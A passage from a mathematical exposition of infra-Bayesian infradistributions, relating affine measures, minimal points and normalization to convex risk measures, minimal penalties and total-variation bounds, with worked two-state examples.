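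The posts state the condition as b ≥ (h′)\*(m), where h′(f) = −h(−f) and the star denotes the convex conjugate. The usual conjugate is for convex functions and h is concave, so the formula uses h′, a convex function whose graph is that of h rotated by 180 degrees about the origin. The conjugate of h′ is the supremum over g of m(g) − h′(g), which becomes the supremum over f of h(f) − m(f) after substituting g = −f. *Towards a Compositional Framework for Convex Analysis (with Applications to Probability Theory)* (2023) defines a separate conjugate for concave functions of n real variables as an infimum, which in the present notation is inf over f of { m(f) − h(f) }. The lowest constant is this concave conjugate with its sign reversed.

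### An example with two affine measures

Take a bad state and a good state, and let a payoff give x in the bad state and y in the good one. Write an affine measure as (mass on the bad state, mass on the good state; b). The two affine measures (1, 1; 0) and (0.5, 0; 0.5) value the payoff at x + y and 0.5x + 0.5, so

h(x, y) = min { x + y, 0.5x + 0.5 }.

A payoff of 0 in the bad state and 1 in the good state has value 0.5. The pair (0.5, 0; 0.5) could come from an observation that leaves half of the original probability, all on the bad state, if the agent would have received a reward of 1 in the other half. The pair (1, 1; 0) has total mass 2, too large for a probability distribution, but the definition allows it.

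### What one can add without changing a value

Different sets of affine measures can have the same functional. For instance, adding the midpoint (0.75, 0.5; 0.25) to the two pairs in the example leaves the functional unchanged. A mixture of affine measures, like a mixture of probability models, is never the only worst case, so taking the convex hull of a set does not change the functional's values.

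Adding limit points to the set doesn't change the worst case either. If pairs in the set converge to a pair outside it, their values m(f) + b converge to the value of the new pair, which therefore cannot be below the infimum. At most, the new pair attains an infimum that no pair attained before.

Convergence here means weak convergence of the measures and ordinary convergence of the constants. Kosoy and Appel considered using total variation distance instead, which compares the probabilities of all events at once. Two environments that behave alike for a very long time and then diverge can be far apart under that distance, but they are close in the weak topology. An agent whose hypotheses leave out the true environment can hope for a hypothesis that stays accurate for a long time, but not for a perfect match.

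Upper completion also adds to the set every sum of a member and a pair (n, c) whose value n(f) + c is non-negative for every payoff f. Such a sum never has a lower value than the original member. In the August 2020 theory, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the worst payoff for a signed measure n is close to 1 where n is negative and close to 0 elsewhere. The value of (n, c) is therefore non-negative for every payoff exactly when c is at least the size of n's total negative mass. The posts call such pairs sa-measures, for signed affine measures.

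For example, (−1, 0; 1) has the value 1 − x, which is non-negative when x ≤ 1. Adding it to (1, 1; 0) gives (0, 1; 1), with value y + 1. This sum has no negative mass, but adding non-negative masses and constants to the original set could not produce it, because every mixture of the two original pairs puts a mass of at least 0.5 on the bad state. A reader of the post asked why the theory needed signed measures when another condition removes them from the part of the set that matters. Appel gave this kind of case as the reason, because without signed pairs there is no neat way to add everything that leaves the values unchanged.

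### Why two complete sets always disagree on some payoff

A separation argument shows that a set cannot grow any further after these three steps. Let H be non-empty, closed, convex and upper-complete, and let (m, b) be a pair outside it. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a hyperplane separates (m, b) from H. This hyperplane is in the space of pairs and its coefficients form a payoff, whereas in the proof for risk measures the hyperplane was in the space of payoffs and its coefficients formed a probability measure.

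In the weak topology, every continuous linear functional of a signed measure is the integral of some continuous function. So the hyperplane consists of a continuous function g and a number c with

m(g) + cb < inf over (n, d) in H of { n(g) + cd }.

For every sa-measure (n, d), n(g) + cd ≥ 0. Otherwise, since H is upper-complete, we could add ever larger multiples of (n, d) to a member of H and drive the infimum to −∞. A unit mass at a point x with constant 0 gives g(x) ≥ 0, and a mass of −1 at x with constant 1 gives g(x) ≤ c. If c were 0, then g would be 0 and the strict inequality would become 0 < 0. So c is positive, and f = g/c is a continuous payoff with values between 0 and 1. Dividing the strict inequality by c gives m(f) + b < h(f).

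Every pair outside H therefore has a value below h on some payoff, so adding it to H would change h. If two complete sets differ, one contains a pair that the other lacks, and their functionals disagree on the payoff f constructed from that pair. The argument also proves half of the duality theorem, namely that computing h from H and then applying the second formula returns H.

The other half starts from h. Computing H from h and then taking the infimum is the same as conjugating h′ twice. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, this recovers a continuous concave h if we set h to −∞ for payoffs outside the permitted range.

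### Minimal points

A complete set is large, and most of its members never determine a value. A minimal point is a member that is not the sum of another member and a non-zero sa-measure. In the example, the minimal points are (1, 1; 0), (0.5, 0; 0.5) and all their mixtures.

Kosoy and Appel prove that every member of a closed set H is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure, which may be zero. In their proof, the members of H below a given one form a compact set, so any descending chain of them has a lower bound in H, and Zorn's lemma gives a minimal point. Since adding an sa-measure never lowers a value, the infimum over the minimal points equals the infimum over all of H. Upper completion leaves the minimal points unchanged. If H is upper complete, completing its set of minimal points recovers H, so the minimal points determine H uniquely.

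A computer can't store every minimal point individually, since even a segment contains infinitely many. For problems with finitely many outcomes, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that stores only the extremal minimal points, those that are not mixtures of others. This is like storing a polygon as a list of its corners. In the two-state example, the agent would store only the two original pairs. The method also suits learning, because the infra-Bayesian update, before normalization, is linear in the pairs, so it sends mixtures to mixtures and creates no new extremal points.

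### What the conditions on the set do to the functional

The August 2020 theory defines an infradistribution by a list of conditions on H. Some give h a property, while others only select one set from all those with the same h.

The set H must be non-empty, since otherwise h would be ∞ for every payoff. It must also be closed and convex. These two conditions make H the largest set that represents its functional, so sets and functionals correspond one to one. The functional h is concave even when H is not convex, because it is a lower envelope of affine functions, though Kosoy and Appel pair concavity of h with convexity of H.

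Upper completeness likewise does not change the values of permitted payoffs, but it makes h equal to −∞ for every payoff that leaves the interval from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires. Suppose a payoff f exceeds 1 at some point x. An upper-complete H contains, for any (m, b) in it, the pair with t less mass at x and a constant larger by t. The value of f under this pair differs from its value under (m, b) by t(1 − f(x)), which tends to −∞ as t grows. If f(x) is negative, adding mass t at x also sends the value to −∞ as t grows.

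The next condition is that no minimal point has negative mass. Then h is an infimum of increasing functionals, so it is increasing. Without this condition, H could be the upper completion of the single pair (1, −0.5; 0.5), whose value x − 0.5y + 0.5 falls as y, the payoff in the good state, rises.

Conversely, if h is increasing, every signed member of H has a non-negative member below it. The complete set in the two-state example contains (1, −1; 2), with value x − y + 2. Raising y to 1 lowers this value to x + 1 but cannot lower h, so x + 1 ≥ h(x, 1) ≥ h(x, y). Therefore (1, 0; 1) also belongs to H, and (1, −1; 2) is not minimal. In general, deleting the negative part of the measure and reducing the constant by the mass deleted gives the non-negative member.

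A bound on the masses of the minimal points makes h Lipschitz. If two payoffs differ by at most d in every state, their values under a pair with mass λ differ by at most λd. So if no minimal point has mass above L, the values of h differ by at most Ld. In the two-state example, the largest mass is 2, and adding 0.1 to the zero payoff raises its value by 0.2, the most this bound allows.

Kosoy and Appel treat the bound as convenient rather than essential. It puts the minimal points inside a compact set, which lets them show, for example, that a set is still closed after an update. They also allow replacing the bound with the weaker requirement that h be uniformly continuous. Suppose there is a single state, with a payoff x between 0 and 1, and h(x) = √x. The minimal points are the tangents to this curve, with mass λ ≥ 1/2 and constant b = 1/(4λ). The curve becomes arbitrarily steep near x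 = 0, so the masses have no upper bound, although h is uniformly continuous.

### Normalization

The last condition is that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 are constant payoffs. A payoff of 0 has the value b under (m, b), so h(0) = 0 means the least constant in the set is 0. A payoff of 1 has the value λ + b, so h(1) = 1 means the least sum of mass and constant is 1. Different members can attain the two minima. In the two-state example, (1, 1; 0) has b = 0 but λ + b = 2, while (0.5, 0; 0.5) has λ + b = 1 but b = 0.5.

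If a set meets all the other conditions, one can normalize it by replacing each pair (m, b) with

(m, b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)).

Normalization subtracts the smallest constant from every constant, then rescales all masses and constants by the same factor. For example, in the coin-toss problem with the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS, each environment retains a mass of 0.5 after the coin lands heads. If the agent plans to say "tails" when the coin lands tails, the constant is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so h(0) = 0.25 and h(1) = 0.75. Normalization gives COPY mass 1 and constant 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS mass 1 and constant 0. The worst-case value of saying "heads" falls from 0.25 to 0, while that of saying "tails" stays at 0.5, so the agent still prefers "tails".

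The formula fails if h(0) = h(1). Because h is increasing, every payoff between 0 and 1 then has the same value, and the only minimal point has no mass. The agent's worst case is a fixed amount that it has already secured, whatever it does. Kosoy and Appel compare this to conditioning on an event of probability 0, where Bayesian normalization also fails.

### From payoffs between 0 and 1 to all bounded payoffs

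In December 2020, Kosoy and Appel let payoffs be any bounded continuous functions. The formulas for h and H still hold, with f ranging over more functions, but fewer pairs are safe to add. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large but not negative, adding a pair with negative mass can lower a value, so only pairs with non-negative masses and constants remain safe. If payoffs can also be negative, adding mass can lower a value too, so only a positive constant is safe to add, and upper completion just raises b.

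The following table shows what this does to the example.

| Affine measure | Value | In H if payoffs lie in [0, 1] | In H if all bounded payoffs are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1; 0) | x + y | yes | yes |
| (0.75, 0.5; 0.25) | 0.75x + 0.5y + 0.25 | yes | yes |
| (0.5, 0; 0.5) | 0.5x + 0.5 | yes | yes |
| (1, 1; 1) | x + y + 1 | yes | yes |
| (2, 1; 0) | 2x + y | yes | no |
| (0, 1; 1) | y + 1 | yes | no |
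| (1, 0; 0) | x | no | no |

The pair (2, 1; 0) is excluded because its value is below that of h for some payoffs, such as x = −1, y = 0, where it gives −2 and h gives −1. The pair (0, 1; 1) is excluded because it gives 1 at x = 2, y = 0, where h gives 1.5.

The two sets can be drawn in three dimensions, with the two masses as horizontal coordinates and b as height. The original pairs are at height 0 above (1, 1) and height 0.5 above (0.5, 0). When all bounded payoffs are allowed, H is a vertical strip above the segment between those points. Its lower edge slopes from height 0.5 down to 0, and it has no upper edge. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, H is a solid region that extends over the entire horizontal plane, including the parts with negative masses, because H contains every signed measure paired with a large enough b. In both cases, the minimal points form the lower edge of the strip.

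The wall makes minimal points easier to find. One starts at any pair in H and lowers b until the pair would leave H, so Zorn's lemma is not needed. The proof that a Lipschitz functional has bounded masses also becomes short. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L and a pair has mass λ > L. On a constant payoff of −t, the pair's value is b − λt, while h(−t) is at least −Lt. For large t the pair's value is below h, so the pair cannot belong to H. With payoffs between 0 and 1, t cannot grow, and Kosoy and Appel needed a much longer argument with three convex sets. The separation argument must now also cover a vertical hyperplane, where c = 0. In that case, the pair's value is too low on a large multiple of g.

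Kosoy and Appel give other reasons for the change. Ordinary probability theory allows expectations of functions with values outside the interval from 0 to 1, and a generalization of it should too. The sets also no longer contain signed measures, which caused a problem because the distance Kosoy and Appel prefer does not match weak convergence for them. Their most important reason was that operations for combining infradistributions behave much better after the change. Appel spent a month trying to make these operations work for payoffs between 0 and 1 before giving up.

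The change also has drawbacks. If an agent's utility always lies between 0 and 1, the values of h for payoffs outside that range are superfluous. The condition h(1) = 1 also becomes more arbitrary. On the original domain, 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible payoffs, but on the larger one Kosoy and Appel could equally have required that h(−1) = −1, or that h(c), for constant payoffs c, have slope 1 at c = 0. They kept the old condition because they had no better one.

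The two versions are not interchangeable. Every infradistribution for payoffs between 0 and 1 has a largest extension to all bounded payoffs, but the minimum of two such extensions, taken payoff by payoff, may not be the largest extension of any infradistribution. The narrower domain also affects how large the constant of a minimal point can be, because the constant is then tested only against payoffs between 0 and 1.

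## Is the constant term of an affine measure the penalty?

When payoffs range over all continuous functions on a compact space and h is cash-additive, the constant b of each minimal point equals the minimal penalty of its probability measure, with a plus sign. This follows from the two definitions in a few steps, but no published work seems to state it outright. Pelessoni and Vicig come close in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, working from the theory of imprecise probability.

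### The proof

Let X be a compact metric space, and let h assign a number to every continuous payoff on X. Suppose that h is increasing, concave and cash-additive, with h(0) = 0. Then −h is a convex risk measure. The functional h is also an infradistribution, because cash additivity gives h(1) = h(0) + 1 = 1 and, together with monotonicity, makes h Lipschitz with constant 1. Both theories therefore apply to h, so we can compare the penalty and the constant term they assign to each measure.

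The infra-Bayesian set of h is

H = { (m, b) : b ≥ sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) } },

where m may at first be any signed measure. This supremum is the intercept from the conjugate route to the penalty formula. There, monotonicity made it infinite for every m with negative mass somewhere, and cash additivity made it infinite unless the total mass λ is 1. The second step needs arbitrarily large constants of both signs, because adding c to f changes h(f) − m(f) by c(1 − λ).

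So m must be a probability measure Q. The condition for membership in H is now

b ≥ sup over f of { h(f) − E_Q[f] } = α(Q),

and the supremum is the formula for the minimal penalty. Hence

H = { (Q, b) : b ≥ α(Q) }.

H is the epigraph of the minimal penalty α, the set of points on or above its graph. With unrestricted payoffs, a minimal point is a pair whose constant cannot be lowered without leaving H, so the minimal points are the pairs (Q, α(Q)) for which α(Q) is finite. A measure with an infinite penalty does not appear in any pair in H.

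Both suprema must run over the same payoffs. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, let h(f) be the largest v such that f ≥ v outside a set of length 0, and let Q be the point mass at 0. A payoff that loses t at 0 and pays nothing elsewhere has value 0 under h and expectation −t under Q. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the penalty of Q is infinite if such discontinuous payoffs are allowed. If only continuous payoffs are allowed, the penalty is 0, because a continuous payoff that loses t at 0 must lose nearly as much on a short interval next to 0, which gives h(f) ≤ f(0) for every continuous f.

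Föllmer and Knispel give a general rule for the penalty of Q when payoffs are restricted from measurable to continuous ones. It is the smallest penalty among the finitely additive measures that give every continuous payoff the same expectation as Q. In the example, one such measure is a limit of uniform distributions on ever shorter intervals next to 0, and its penalty is 0. The constant b agrees with the penalty computed from continuous payoffs.

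### What the epigraph looks like

In the earlier example with a fair and a pessimistic model, the minimal penalty was 10q − 5 when the probability q of the bad state was between 1/2 and 4/5, and infinite otherwise. If we plot q horizontally and b vertically, H is a vertical strip whose lower edge rises from b = 0 at q = 0.5 to b = 3 at q = 0.8. Written as affine measures, the ends of this edge are (0.5, 0.5; 0) and (0.8, 0.2; 3). In the entropic example, the lower edge is the graph of relative entropy.

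Föllmer and colleagues construct many other penalties from statistical distances. For a suitable convex function g, they set α(Q) = E_P[g(dQ/dP)], where P is a reference model. Take two equally likely states and g(z) = (z − 1)². A measure that gives the first state probability q then has the penalty (2q − 1)², so the lower edge of H is a parabola that touches 0 at q = 1/2. For a payoff of x in the first state and y in the second, minimizing the expectation plus the penalty gives

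h(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − (x − y)²/16

as long as x and y differ by at most 4. This is the mean of the payoff minus a quarter of its variance. For larger differences, the worst case puts all the probability on the worse state, and the value is the smaller payoff plus 1.

Every point on the parabola is an extremal minimal point. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built stores a finite list of such points, so it could only approximate this infradistribution.

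In these examples the constant was a penalty from the start. The coin-toss problem gives one that began as a remembered reward. After the coin lands heads and the agent normalizes, the environment COPY has mass 1 and constant 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has mass 1 and constant 0. The masses are equal because the coin is fair in both environments. If we treat the two environments as the states, with a reward of x in COPY and y in REVERSE HEADS, the functional is

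h(x, y) = min { x + 0.5, y }.

The function h is cash-additive and h(0) = 0, so its negative is a convex risk measure. A model that gives COPY probability q has the minimal penalty q/2. The constant of 0.5 reflects the larger reward that the agent's plan would have earned in COPY if the coin had landed tails. As a penalty, it makes COPY less likely to determine the worst case. A supervisor who used this risk measure would accept a loss of up to 0.5 in COPY but no loss in REVERSE HEADS.

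### Checking cash additivity on sure payoffs

Cash additivity is a condition on all payoffs, but for an infradistribution it is enough to check the constant ones. Kosoy and Appel prove that these three conditions are equivalent when all bounded continuous payoffs are allowed:

- h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every payoff f and every real number c.
- h(c) = c for every real number c.
- λ = 1 at every minimal point.

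Setting f = 0 in the first condition gives the second. The second implies the third because a pair with mass λ and constant b assigns the sure payoff c the value λc + b, which must be at least h(c) = c for every c. A pair with λ = 1.1 and b = 5 violates this at c = −51, where its value is −51.1. A pair with λ = 0.9 and b = 5 violates it at c = 51, where its value is 50.9. A larger b only moves the violation to a c further from 0. Finally, if every minimal point has mass 1, adding c to a payoff raises its value under each of them by c, so it also raises the infimum by c.

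Checking only non-negative constants is not enough. Kosoy's functional min { 3f(0), f(1) } assigns every sure gain its face value, but it assigns −3 to a sure loss of 1.

The theorem also relies on concavity. Suppose an investor weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, so that the utility of x is x for gains and 2x for losses, and values a payoff by its certainty equivalent. Every sure payoff is then worth its face value. With two equally likely states, the payoff (−1, 2) is worth 0, but adding 1 in both states gives (0, 3), which is worth 1.5 instead of 1. Although the utility function is concave, the valuation is not, since (−2, 1) and (0, 3) are worth −0.75 and 1.5, which average 0.375, while their midpoint (−1, 2) is worth 0.

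On a compact space, an infradistribution is the negative of a convex risk measure if and only if it maps every constant payoff to that constant.

### Plus or minus

The sign follows from the definition of an affine measure, which requires b ≥ 0. The minimal penalty α(Q) of a functional with h(0) = 0 is also nonnegative, so if b were equal to −α(Q), only measures with penalty 0 could appear in H.

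"Negated penalty" is still a correct description of the constant in some other formulas. In the example with the fair and the pessimistic model, take a payoff of 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one. Its expectation is 10 under the fair model and 4 under the pessimistic one, so its value and its risk are

h(f) = min { 10 + 0, 4 + 3 } = 7,

ρ(f) = max { −10 − 0, −4 − 3 } = −7.

If we read the second line as an expected loss plus a constant, the constant for the pessimistic model is −3. The risk measure in *Capital Requirement for Achieving Acceptability* also has this form. It is the supremum over Q of E_Q[−f] + k(Q), where the constant k(Q) depends on the measure Q, and −k is a penalty for this risk measure.

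The minus sign also comes from the concave conjugate, inf over f of { E_Q[f] − h(f) }. For the pessimistic model, the payoff above gives 4 − 7 = −3, and no payoff gives less, so the conjugate is −3. The constant in the affine measure is the negative of the conjugate, which is 3.

Pelessoni and Vicig use the letter α for both a penalty and a negated penalty. They work with lower previsions, which can be thought of as the highest prices at which a person would buy a payoff, and upper previsions, the lowest prices at which the person would sell it. The lower prevision of f is an infimum of P(f) + α(P) over expectations P, and the upper prevision is a supremum of the same form. If the zero payoff has price 0, the smallest α in the lower prevision is 0, so α is a penalty there, while the largest α in the upper prevision is 0, so α is a negated penalty. They define the risk measure ρ(f) as the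 upper prevision of −f, so its α is also a negated penalty.

These differences are only in notation, but changing the sign in h itself gives a different rule. Pelessoni and Vicig describe an assessor who asks several experts to value a payoff, reduces each valuation by an amount for caution or distrust, and takes the lowest result. Suppose expert A values a payoff at 5, expert B values it at 4, and the assessor distrusts B and deducts 3 from B's valuation. The result is min { 5, 1 } = 1, so the distrusted expert determines the value. If the 3 were added as a penalty instead, the result would be min { 5, 7 } = 5, and B's opinion would have no effect.

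Pelessoni and Vicig do not defend the assessor's rule, but they say that people sometimes use such rules in practice. If the experts value the zero payoff at 0, the rule values it at −3. To restore h(0) = 0, Pelessoni and Vicig suggest subtracting this value from every value. This changes the constants to 3 for A and 0 for B, so the penalty now falls on the trusted expert.

### The largest set and the smallest penalty

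A convex risk measure has many penalty functions, and an infradistribution has many generating sets. Each theory has a canonical representative, and under the present conditions the two are the same.

Let β be any penalty function that represents h, and let G be the set of pairs (Q, β(Q)) for which β(Q) is finite. Let K be the smallest closed, convex and upper-complete set that contains G. Since β(Q) ≥ α(Q), G lies inside H. H is also closed, convex and upper-complete, so it contains K. For every payoff f, the infimum over K is therefore at least the infimum over H and at most the infimum over G. Both bounds equal h(f), so K has the functional h. By the separation argument of the previous section, two complete sets with the same functional are equal, so K = H.

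If β is the penalty function in the two-model example that is finite for only two models, G consists of two points. The convex hull adds the segment between them, and upper completion adds everything above the segment. If β were also 5 for the model with q = 0.65, the result would be the same, because the segment's height there is 1.5 and upper completion already adds the point (0.65, 5).

The closure matters if β has gaps. In the parabola example, if β(Q) is (2q − 1)² when q is rational and ∞ otherwise, β still represents h, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every q. However, for a payoff of 0 in the first state and √2 in the second, the minimizing q is irrational, so no measure with a finite penalty attains the infimum. Closing G restores the missing points of the parabola.

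These operations make the penalty function β convex and lower semicontinuous, since a function has these two properties exactly when its epigraph is convex and closed. Lowering a function enlarges its epigraph, so the smallest penalty function corresponds to the largest set.

### Corresponding terms

When all masses equal 1, the normalization conditions h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 are also equivalent, because h(0) is the smallest constant and h(1) is 1 plus that constant. Some measure attains the smallest penalty of 0, because α is lower semicontinuous and the probability measures on a compact space form a compact set.

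The minimal penalty function of a coherent risk measure takes only the values 0 and ∞, so its minimal points all have λ = 1 and b = 0, and its infradistribution is crisp. Positive homogeneity makes the constants b equal 0, but without cash additivity the masses λ could still differ from 1.

The acceptance set consists of the payoffs f whose value is at least 0 under every member of H. It is the intersection of the half-spaces E_Q[f] ≥ −α(Q), one for each minimal point (Q, α(Q)).

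| Convex risk measure | In terms of h | Infradistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cash additivity | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 at every minimal point |
| Minimal penalty of Q | sup over f of { h(f) − E_Q[f] } | Smallest b with (Q, b) in H |
| Smallest penalty is 0 | h(0) = 0 | Normalization |
| Coherent | Also h(tf) = t h(f) for t ≥ 0 | Crisp |
| Acceptance set | { f : h(f) ≥ 0 } | Payoffs with m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every (m, b) in H |

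### The near match in imprecise probability

Pelessoni and Vicig wrote soon after convex risk measures appeared, and their theory already contains most of this correspondence. Their convex lower previsions are the functionals h = −ρ, except that h may be defined on an arbitrary set D of bounded payoffs. They consider all pairs (Q, r) of an expectation Q and a number r with

Q(f) + r ≥ h(f) for every f in D,

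and they show that h is a convex lower prevision exactly when it is the infimum of Q(f) + r over these pairs. This is the set H with every mass fixed at 1, although Q may be only finitely additive. Their representation theorem asks for some function α that works, and does not single out the smallest r for each Q.

They also prove that the pairs extend h from D to all bounded payoffs, and that this extension is the smallest one that is still a convex lower prevision. Suppose a person would pay 0 for the zero payoff and at most 4 for a payoff of 0 in the bad state and 10 in the good one, and that we know nothing else about this person's prices. If q is the probability of the bad state, the two prices require r ≥ 0 and 10(1 − q) + r ≥ 4, so the smallest possible r is

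α(q) = max { 0, 10q − 6 }.

The expected value of the second payoff is less than 4 under a model with q above 0.6, and the model's penalty makes up the difference. For a payoff of 0 or 5, the extension gives a price of 2, half the price of the second payoff. For a payoff of 0 or 20, it gives only 4. The two known prices guarantee no more than that, since a person could assign both and still value the payoff of 0 or 20 no more than the second payoff.

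Aryal and colleagues compare infra-Bayesianism with credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions, and identify the constant in an affine measure as an extra component. The constant distinguishes infradistributions from credal sets but not from convex lower previsions, whose pairs also contain a constant. Those pairs, however, have no counterpart to a mass λ other than 1.

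## What changes when payoffs must lie between 0 and 1?

The minimal penalty of a measure is a supremum over payoffs. In the August 2020 version of infra-Bayesianism, the constant term is the corresponding supremum over only continuous payoffs with values between 0 and 1. Restricting the payoffs cannot increase the supremum, and for many measures it makes the constant term strictly smaller than the penalty. No published work seems to give a formula for this smaller value, but one follows from a standard minimax theorem.

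### The total variation formula

Let X be a compact metric space, let h be an increasing, concave and cash-additive functional on all continuous payoffs with h(0) = 0, and let α be its minimal penalty. Now restrict h to payoffs f with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1. The least constant that a probability measure μ can have in the infra-Bayesian set is

b(μ) = sup over f of { h(f) − E_μ[f] }.

Writing h(f) as a worst case over measures ν gives

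b(μ) = sup over f of min over ν of { α(ν) + E_ν[f] − E_μ[f] }.

A measure ν with α(ν) > 1 never attains this minimum, because E_ν[f] + α(ν) would exceed 1, while h(f) is at most 1. The other measures form a compact convex set on which α is finite. The expression in braces is affine in f, and convex and lower semicontinuous in ν. Under these conditions, Sion's minimax theorem allows us to exchange the supremum and the minimum:

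b(μ) = min over ν of { α(ν) + sup over f of (E_ν[f] − E_μ[f]) }.

The inner supremum has a familiar value. To make E_ν[f] − E_μ[f] as large as possible, f should be 1 where ν has more mass than μ and 0 elsewhere. Such a payoff may be discontinuous, but continuous payoffs come arbitrarily close to the same result. The result is the total variation distance TV(μ, ν), the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any one event. Hence

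b(μ) = min over ν of { α(ν) + TV(μ, ν) }.

Some measure ν has penalty 0, and total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the constant b(μ) is now at most 1 for every probability measure μ, even where α(μ) is infinite. Setting ν = μ shows that b(μ) ≤ α(μ), and the triangle inequality shows that b(μ) and b(μ′) differ by at most TV(μ, μ′). The function b is the largest with these two properties, because any other function g that has them satisfies g(μ) ≤ g(ν) + TV(μ, ν) ≤ α(ν) + TV(μ, ν) for every ν, and so g(μ) ≤ b(μ). The constants therefore equal α everywhere only if α(μ) and α(μ′) also differ by at most TV(μ, μ′) for all μ and μ′.

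The additional finite constants come from the signed pairs in the upper completion. If the minimum in the formula occurs at some ν other than μ, then (μ, b(μ)) is the sum of (ν, α(ν)) and the signed pair (μ − ν, TV(μ, ν)), and so is not a minimal point. Every minimal point still has the form (ν, α(ν)). Restricting payoffs to between 0 and 1 removes some minimal points but does not change the constants of the rest.

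### A fair coin and the entropic functional

Suppose there are two states and h is the expectation under P = (1/2, 1/2). On the full domain, the penalty is 0 at P and infinite at every other measure. On the restricted domain, the constant for the measure (q, 1 − q) is |q − 1/2|, which is its total variation distance from P. For q = 0.9, the payoff that is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second has expectation 0.5 under P and 0.1 under (0.9, 0.1), and the difference of 0.4 is the constant. On the full domain, the payoff in the second state can be any t, so the difference 0.4t can grow without limit and the penalty is infinite.

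The entropic functional h(f) = −log E_P[exp(−f)] has relative entropy as its penalty. If P is a fair coin and q is the probability of heads under another distribution, relative entropy has slope log(q/(1 − q)) as a function of q. This slope lies between −1 and 1 when q is between 0.269 and 0.731, and in that range the infradistribution's constant term equals the penalty. As q moves beyond the range toward 0 or 1, the constant term grows at rate 1 while the penalty grows faster.

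| q | Fair coin: penalty | Fair coin: constant | Entropic: penalty | Entropic: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | ∞ | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.731 | ∞ | 0.231 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | ∞ | 0.300 | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | ∞ | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.280 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.380 |

At the point mass on the first state, the constant is 0.111 + 0.269 = 0.380. This is also the entropic value of the payoff that is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, whose expectation under the point mass is 0. Reaching the full penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.693 would require payoffs that grow without limit in the second state.

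The constant term equals the penalty over a wider range of q when the investor is more risk-averse. For risk aversion θ, the penalty is relative entropy divided by θ, and its slope reaches 1 where log(q/(1 − q)) = θ. For θ = 5, the two are equal for all q between 0.007 and 0.993. For θ = 0.1, they are equal only between 0.475 and 0.525, because a nearly risk-neutral investor has a very steep penalty.

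Some penalized models no longer affect the value at all. In the earlier example with a fair model and a pessimistic model with penalty 3, the minimal penalty was 10q − 5 for q between 0.5 and 0.8, where q is the probability of the bad state. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the pessimistic model gives a total of at least 3 and the fair model gives at most 1, so the fair model always determines the value. The restricted functional is the expectation under P, with the constants |q − 1/2|, and the pessimistic model cannot be recovered from it.

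The outcome depends on the unit in which we measure payoffs. If they may lie between 0 and L, the same argument gives

b(μ) = min over ν of { α(ν) + L · TV(μ, ν) }.

Only the width L of the payoff range matters, because adding a constant to f leaves h(f) − E_μ[f] unchanged. In the two-model example, L = 10 is enough to recover 10q − 5 between the two models. As L increases, the constant of each measure rises to its full penalty.

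### Many penalties with the same values

Economists encountered the same effect in variational preferences, which apply the penalty formula to utilities. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a fixed utility function, only one convex, lower semicontinuous penalty represents a given preference if utility is unbounded. If utility is bounded, there is a smallest and a largest such penalty, and every convex, lower semicontinuous function between them also represents the preference.

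The smallest penalty is the supremum of h(f) − E_μ[f] over the available payoffs, and it cannot exceed the length of the utility range. On a finite state space with utilities between 0 and 1, it is the constant b(μ). The largest penalty equals the smallest at every measure that is a worst case for some payoff strictly inside the range. In the entropic example, the largest penalty is relative entropy for q between 0.269 and 0.731 and infinite outside that interval. The values of payoffs between 0 and 1 are therefore the same whether the point mass has a penalty of 0.380, 0.693 or ∞.

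Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue that the smallest penalty describes a person's attitude to uncertainty, and the largest describes the uncertainty the person perceives. They define perceived uncertainty through the rankings of which the person is sure. The person is sure that f is at least as good as g if mixing both with any third payoff in the same proportions never reverses the ranking. Up to closure, the measures with a finite largest penalty determine these rankings. The person is sure that f is at least as good as g exactly when f's expected payoff is at least g's under every such measure.

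For someone who maximizes expected utility under P, the largest penalty is 0 at P and infinite elsewhere, so P is the only model that counts. But on the restricted domain the smallest penalty is finite at every measure, whatever the agent believes. A finite constant therefore doesn't show that the agent takes a model seriously, and the minimal points are a better guide.

### Why sure payoffs no longer test cash additivity

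On the full domain, an infradistribution is cash-additive if it maps every constant payoff to that constant. On the restricted domain this test fails. Consider

h(f) = min { f(1), f(2)/2 + 1/2 }

on two states. For a sure payoff c between 0 and 1, the first term is c and the second is at least c, so h(c) = c. For the payoff (0.8, 0), the terms are 0.8 and 0.5, so the value is 0.5. Adding 0.2 in both states gives (1, 0.2), with terms 1 and 0.6. The value rises by only 0.1, to 0.6, because the second affine measure has mass 1/2.

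The formula assigns the value 2 to a sure payoff of 3, which would show the failure, but payoffs on the restricted domain cannot exceed 1. Kosoy and Appel noted in December 2020 that h(c) = c is a far weaker condition than cash additivity on this domain.

When the minimal points have bounded masses, the sure payoff 1/2 has the value 1/2 exactly when some minimal point is a probability measure with constant 0. Suppose first that the value is 1/2. Then some minimal point with mass λ and constant b satisfies λ/2 + b = 1/2, so b and λ + b have the average 1/2. Normalization requires b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1, so b = 0 and λ = 1. Conversely, if such a minimal point exists, the value h(c) of the sure payoff c is at most c, and concavity together with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 makes it at least c. Checking the value of 1/2 is therefore a weak test, since it places no restriction on the masses of the other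 minimal points.

Ball (2023), in *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations*, keeps the two properties apart. A functional is normalized if it maps constants to themselves, and vertically invariant if

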